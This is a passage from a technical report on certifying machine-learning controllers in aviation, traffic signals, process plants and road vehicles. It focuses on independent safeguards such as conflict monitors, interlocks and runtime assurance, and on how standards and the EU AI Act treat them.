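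The developers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. A nuisance trip during a low-level attack run could itself be dangerous. The system therefore waits until it is almost too late to recover, by which point an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

By the early 2020s, the air force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a late, forceful takeover can work in service, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because the unassured function here is a trained person. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is a kind of pedigree, though it doesn't fully cover the ways people fail. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground without noticing, so the system seldom has to act. A learned autopilot might trigger the system much more often and in stranger situations, and the F-16 record doesn't show how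 well it would work in those conditions.

Designers have adapted the system to light aircraft and to small and large drones. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a design, contributed by the FAA specialist, for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A recovery function backs up the autopilot. The pilot backs up both and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

### The rules for machine learning in late 2026

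Bezzecchi and colleagues say Europe takes a standards-first approach, while the United States puts applications first. EASA sorts AI systems into three levels according to their authority. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works in a team with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, how much assurance a system needs also depends on how severe a failure would be, as with conventional equipment.

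EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. The rules address Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

A learned controller that flies a drone without human supervision would probably belong in EASA's Level 3, which so far appears only in exploratory guidance. EASA (2026) added Level 3 and reinforcement learning to the latest draft of its concept paper on AI and accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

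Under existing guidance, an applicant has to provide "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on data it hasn't seen. For example, the applicant has to document where the training data came from and put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and won't accept any at level A or B.

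The FAA has no equivalent set of rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours working within existing processes, starting with low-risk uses, and choosing models that stop learning before they enter service. Where existing processes don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in a document called an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without much risk. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, an account of its training data, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

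Industry is writing a common standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, as ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a version that covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, up to level C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report, and its working group's page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

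A manufacturer that trains a controller by reinforcement learning therefore has no finished aviation standard to follow for the learning process. This makes a safeguard built to F3269 more attractive, because that standard applies regardless of how the controller was developed.

### How much credit should a monitor earn?

In 2020, Cofer, an engineer at Collins, argued for treating the learned part as untrusted. Certification requires a manufacturer to show that software does what it should and nothing else. Cofer argued that a verified safeguard could keep any unexpected behavior by the network from affecting the aircraft's safety. He said the aim of F3269 was to get the FAA to agree that an operator could keep improving a drone's complex function without certifying the drone again.

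EASA is much stricter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not lower a learned component's level for being only one part of a larger system. On that reading, even the two-part rule, which could lower an autopilot from level A to C, may not apply when the autopilot is a neural network. The SAE and EUROCAE draft limits the individual item to level C, which seems to leave more room for such a design.

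Three practical problems support asking for evidence about the learned part. The first is frequent takeovers, which matter because no safeguard works every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard fails once in 100,000 demands, although aviation doesn't normally assign such figures to software errors. To stay within one catastrophe in a billion hours, the safeguard could then be needed no more than once in 10,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a takeover, compared with three billion hours of testing if there were no safeguard. The safeguard therefore cuts the hours needed by a factor of 100,000, but the remaining evidence has to come from the learned part.

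Loss of the function can also do harm. If a learned landing system hands over on one approach in a hundred and the recovery is to climb away and try again, every flight may still be safe. But at an airport with 40 such landings an hour, an aircraft would abandon its approach every two and a half hours on average, and each repeat approach uses fuel and needs a new gap in the traffic. If a drone's only recovery is flight termination, every takeover destroys or at least grounds it.

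A monitor may not catch a misleading output. The Collins network could recommend an altitude that is legal and flyable but wasteful, and the recommendation would pass every limit check. On a cockpit display, a plausible wrong value is generally more dangerous than a blank screen, because the crew may act on it. Functions like these need evidence of the model's accuracy, which the FAA asked Collins to provide even at level D.

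Most supporters of runtime assurance accept part of this argument. Hobbs and colleagues want runtime assurance to add to existing confidence in a controller. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on light-aircraft autopilots, which concluded that designers needn't treat the complex function as a complete black box and can claim partial credit for whatever assurance it has. They also say that runtime assurance makes the operation safe, and that it is a misconception to think it certifies the controller.

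EASA's containment rule already combines the two positions. The termination system removes the need to prove the autopilot correct, while the first condition, an acceptably low chance of leaving the permitted volume, limits how often the system may be needed. The same approach could work for other learned functions, with the maximum takeover rate set by how reliable the safeguard is and how disruptive a recovery is.

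It would make upgrades less easy than promised, though. If the safety case includes a takeover rate, each retrained version needs its own 30,000 hours, which would take ten test aircraft three years at 1,000 hours a year each. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain every month would have to get most of its evidence from simulation and persuade the authority that takeovers happen about as often in the simulator as in real flight.

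## What do industrial, road and AI rules require?

The rules for traffic signals mainly cover hardware. An agency can specify a monitor in detail and test it on a bench before installing it, without examining the timing policy.

### Bench tests and purchasing

WSDOT (2024) describes test method T 423, which Washington State uses to check the monitor in a new cabinet. A technician removes the monitor and connects it to a tester that simulates failing supply voltages and conflicting lamp signals. The technician also replaces the monitor's original programming card with a laboratory card that has every diode in place. Each diode on this kind of card marks a forbidden pair of channels, so the monitor should treat every pair as a conflict, which makes 120 pairs on a 16-channel monitor. After the test, the technician records a pass or fail, refits the original card and puts the monitor back.

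A pass shows that the electronics can catch a conflict, but not that the original card suits the intersection, because that card is out of the monitor during the test. The wrong card that Hennigan described would have gone back into the cabinet unchecked. Toronto's procedure, in which a technician works through a conflict sheet at the roadside, could catch that error. The timing computer isn't involved in the Washington test, so a policy that holds a side street at red for ten minutes can't affect the result.

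In California, Caltrans' *Transportation Electrical Equipment Specifications* (2025) requires each cabinet to contain a Model 2212 monitor and follow version 02.02 of the cabinet standard, the one before the 2022 draft. Where the two documents conflict, the state's own requirements take precedence. For the fallback display, the state requires that the flash transfer relays sit in sealed metal cans filled with dry nitrogen, which keeps their contacts from corroding, and that a covered switch let a person start the flash by hand.

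The cabinet's drawer must also hold a spare memory key for the monitor, which lets a technician restore service quickly. A blank key permits no pairs and is harmless, but one with an old copy of the table could bring back a mistake that engineers have since corrected.

The latest revision no longer requires the monitor to be isolated, whether by an isolation transformer or by other means. Isolation makes it harder for one electrical surge to damage both the monitor and the equipment it checks. Dropping the requirement makes the monitor less independent, though the effect on common-cause failures may be small because the cabinet still needs a surge suppressor for each switch pack.

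### Signals that may go without a monitor

In 2011 a manufacturer asked the US government whether portable traffic signals at work zones need conflict monitors. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) replied that agencies should use a monitor but may choose something else if an engineering study or an engineer's judgement supports it. Some agencies had already accepted a worker who operates the signals by hand and can step in after a malfunction, and others had accepted electronic means other than a monitor. The agency, not the manufacturer, must make this decision and be able to defend it if someone sues after a crash.

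The letter interprets the 2009 edition of the federal manual, so an agency would have to check that the new edition leaves it the same freedom. A vendor could try to present a learned controller's own software as an adequate alternative. The letter doesn't rule this out, but the agency would have to defend a safeguard that isn't independent of the controller.

A table of permitted pairs covers only part of the danger at these signals. Suppose traffic in both directions takes turns on one lane past a 200-metre work zone. A car at 30 km/h needs 24 seconds to get through. If one end turns green three seconds after the other turns red, cars meet head-on even though the greens never overlap. The safeguard therefore needs a minimum clearance time for each site.

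### Safety integrity levels

Industrial standards set numerical reliability targets for safeguards. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to one safety function, such as "close the feed valve if the pressure passes 8 bar", not to a whole plant. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the level limits its probability of failure on demand (PFD); if it has to act more often, the level limits the frequency of its dangerous failures.

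| Level | PFD, for at most one demand a year | Risk falls by a factor of | With more frequent demands, one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

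The signal monitor from the earlier reliability example has one dangerous failure in a million hours and a PFD of 0.0044. Behind a conventional controller that makes one demand every ten years, it is within the SIL 2 band. If a learned controller replaces it and makes 50 demands a year, the last column applies, and the same monitor narrowly misses SIL 2.

Besides meeting the numerical target, a SIL claim must satisfy IEC 61508's requirements for how engineers design and check the safety function. These requirements get stricter at each higher level, as they do in aviation. The software tables in the 2010 edition advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice covers AI inside the safety function, so it doesn't apply to a learned controller outside it.

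### Control and shutdown in a process plant

IEC 61511 applies the same levels to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Its terms for a plant's control and shutdown systems are "basic process control system" and "safety instrumented system". If the control system doesn't meet the standard, the shutdown system must be separate enough that a control failure can't compromise it. The two may share a part such as a pressure sensor only if an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

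The standard also limits what a plant may claim for an ordinary control system. The plant may claim that the system reduces risk by a factor of no more than 10 when it serves as a layer of protection. If a failure of the system could itself cause danger, the plant may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

A learned controller normally belongs on the control side, so the claim that a vessel won't burst depends on the shutdown system and on how often the controller is assumed to need it. Suppose a company accepts one burst in 5,000 years. If a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the trip point once in ten years, the shutdown function needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002 or less, which is SIL 2. If a learned controller does so once a year, the PFD must be 0.0002 or less, which is SIL 3. If it does so ten times a year,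 the function must fail dangerously no more than once in about 44 million hours, which is also SIL 3, but the plant would shut down ten times a year. The shutdown system doesn't support claims about product quality or energy use at any SIL.

The demand rate is hard to establish for a new policy. Even the four-year record at Yokkaichi is consistent with 0.75 failures a year. If each failure led to a demand, this hypothetical vessel would need SIL 3. To show with 95% confidence that demands occur no more than once in ten years on average, an operator would need about 30 years without a demand.

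Software that filters the learned controller's commands can reduce the demands on the interlock, but the standard limits how much credit a company can claim for it. For a filter in the plant's ordinary control system, the company could claim at most a tenfold reduction, even if the filter rejected 99% of bad commands in tests. It could probably claim no reduction for a filter on the same computer as the learned controller, because one failure could disable both. To claim more than a tenfold reduction, the company would have to build the filter to the standard for safety functions.

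### When the controller is retrained

Retraining doesn't alter the shutdown system's sensors, logic or valves, so their test records still apply. But it can undermine the assumptions behind the design. Suppose the system trips at 8 bar, the vessel can withstand 10, and the feed valve takes 5 seconds to close. The old policy never raised the pressure faster than 0.1 bar a second, so the valve had at least 20 seconds to close. If a retrained policy opens valves further and raises the pressure at 0.5 bar a second, it reaches 10 bar after 4 seconds, before the feed valve has closed, and the vessel may burst even though the shutdown system worked as designed.

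IEC 61511 requires a company to analyse how a change affects safety before making it, and to compare the rate of demands on the safety system in operation with the rate it assumed. Engineers can avoid repeating most of this work after every retraining by basing the original analysis on the worst command the equipment can carry out. For example, a restriction plate in the feed pipe limits how fast the pressure can rise under any policy. After each retraining, engineers then mainly need to assess whether demands will become more frequent.

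### Standards for AI with a conventional safeguard

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the interlock pattern directly. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as well as AI used inside safety functions or to design them. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

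TR 5469 sorts AI into usage levels by its influence on safety functions. Level C covers AI that isn't part of a safety function but changes how often the function has to act. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because it is segregated and its behaviour is limited. Most learned controllers behind an interlock are probably in level C, even with complete electrical separation, because they change how often the interlock has to act.

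A successor, TS 22440, is being developed in three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements and became a registered project in May 2024. The proposal for the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers guidance on architectures and again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. None of the parts appears to have been published, so a plant that installs a learned controller today still has to rely on IEC 61508 and IEC 61511.

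For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers AI in the vehicle, not roadside equipment, and supplements ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D. A designer may divide a grade D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, one that meets grade D and one with no safety grade. A learned steering function could in principle be the ungraded part if a conventional limiter kept the steering force within safe bounds. A safeguard against hitting pedestrians is harder to build this way because it needs its own way to detect them.

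PAS 8800 adds guidance on the AI itself, including its training data and its performance after the vehicle is sold. Conventional monitors and redundant channels can support the safety argument, but it still needs evidence about the AI itself. The document is provisional, since ISO must either turn a publicly available specification into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

### The EU AI Act

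The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. In infrastructure, the high-risk class covers AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

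In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under separate EU safety laws, such as pressure equipment, the date is now 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a private water company could keep an old controller outside the rules for longer than a city could. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

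The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. AI that serves only to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A learned controller behind an interlock is usually there to save time or energy, not to provide protection. Its classification therefore depends on what happens when it fails, and the definition doesn't say whether to assume that the interlock works. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) recommend considering any redundant or backup system that could prevent the harm. They set no standard of reliability or independence for this backup, so a software limit on the controller's own computer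 might count for as much as a signal monitor.

The draft's examples treat separate safeguards unevenly.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Watches traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic but triggers no changes that affect safety | No | Traffic systems can work without it |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
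| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect a problem but not act on it |
| Forecasts demand on the electricity grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

In the gas pipeline and electricity examples, separate safety systems help keep the AI out of the high-risk class. The traffic-light example doesn't mention the signal monitor. A related example, about a system that exchanges data with road users, lists collisions between crossing streams of traffic among the dangers, although a monitor guards against them. It also lists gridlock and blocked ambulances, which a monitor can't prevent. The high-risk label seems justified for a learned signal controller, because the monitor covers only one of the ways the controller can hurt people.

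A pump scheduler behind float switches is harder to classify. The switches prevent an overflow but not an empty tank, and the draft focuses more on physical harm than on loss of service. An empty tank can involve both, since it can leave a town without water for firefighting.

A learned safeguard is a much clearer case, because the draft's list of safety functions includes AI that triggers a safe stop and AI that supervises another safety system. A conventional interlock isn't AI, so the Act doesn't regulate it. Designers therefore have a legal reason as well as a technical one to keep machine learning out of the safeguard.

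The draft narrows the rules further by applying them only when the user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical, so two cities running identical signal controllers could have different duties. Gas treatment is on the list of sectors, so the rules could apply to a European plant like Fadhili if its controller were a safety component. Purifying butadiene, as the column at Yokkaichi does, isn't on the list, though a safety component there might still fall under the rules through laws on pressure equipment or machinery.

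All of this could change, because the draft predates the July amendment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

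Even for a high-risk system, the Act doesn't require an independent interlock. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, and its rules on human oversight include a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, and the agencies count systems that direct road traffic as part of it.

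The guidance recommends that operators set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, and have a failsafe that restores conventional automation or manual operation. This is close to a simplex architecture. But the guidance doesn't call for an independent interlock or require the threshold check to run on separate hardware, although the agencies warn that attackers may manipulate AI to get around safety measures.

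CISA and its partners put more weight on people. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Keeping a human in the loop suits a slow process like the one at Yokkaichi, but not the speed-limit policy on Interstate 24, which averaged more than two decisions a second. A person can supervise such a system but can't approve each decision, so protection that must act at that speed has to be automatic.

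According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An operator who followed this advice could use a panel of language models to screen proposed changes to a plant, but could not rely on it as the last safeguard.

Other advice is harder to apply to learned control. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to the network. A program that only makes recommendations can work this way, but a cloud-based controller like Google's cooling system has to send commands back in. The guidance also suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This would make an interlock worse, because a fixed limit is much easier to verify. An operator can instead use anomaly detection for early warnings and keep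 the fixed trip in place.

### Which texts require independence?

The older rules, written for particular kinds of equipment, have the strictest requirements for separate safeguards. The newer texts on AI contain more about the controller and less about what should stop it.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Position on an independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| US signal rules | In force | Monitor compulsory at permanent signals; advised at portable ones under the 2011 letter |
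| IEC 61511 | Published standard, widely used as good practice | Shutdown system must be separate from an ordinary control system |
| TR 5469 | Published, information only | Describes the arrangement but doesn't require it |
| TS 22440 | In preparation | Within its planned scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, provisional | One possible measure among several |
| EU AI Act | In force, but infrastructure duties start in December 2027 | Not required; the draft guidelines give it some weight in classification |
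| Cyber agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Recommends a fallback without AI, but not separate hardware |

European practice for traffic signals also differs from American practice because EN 12675 requires monitoring but not a second device. A learned signal controller in Europe could therefore be classed as high-risk and meet every duty of that class even if one device both times the lights and checks them.

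None of these texts sets a general limit on how often a learned controller may trigger its safeguard. IEC 61511 comes closest, because it requires plant operators to notice when demands on the safeguard exceed the assumed rate and to deal with the difference. The signal rules described here give cities no equivalent duty, although their signal monitors already record the faults they would need to count.
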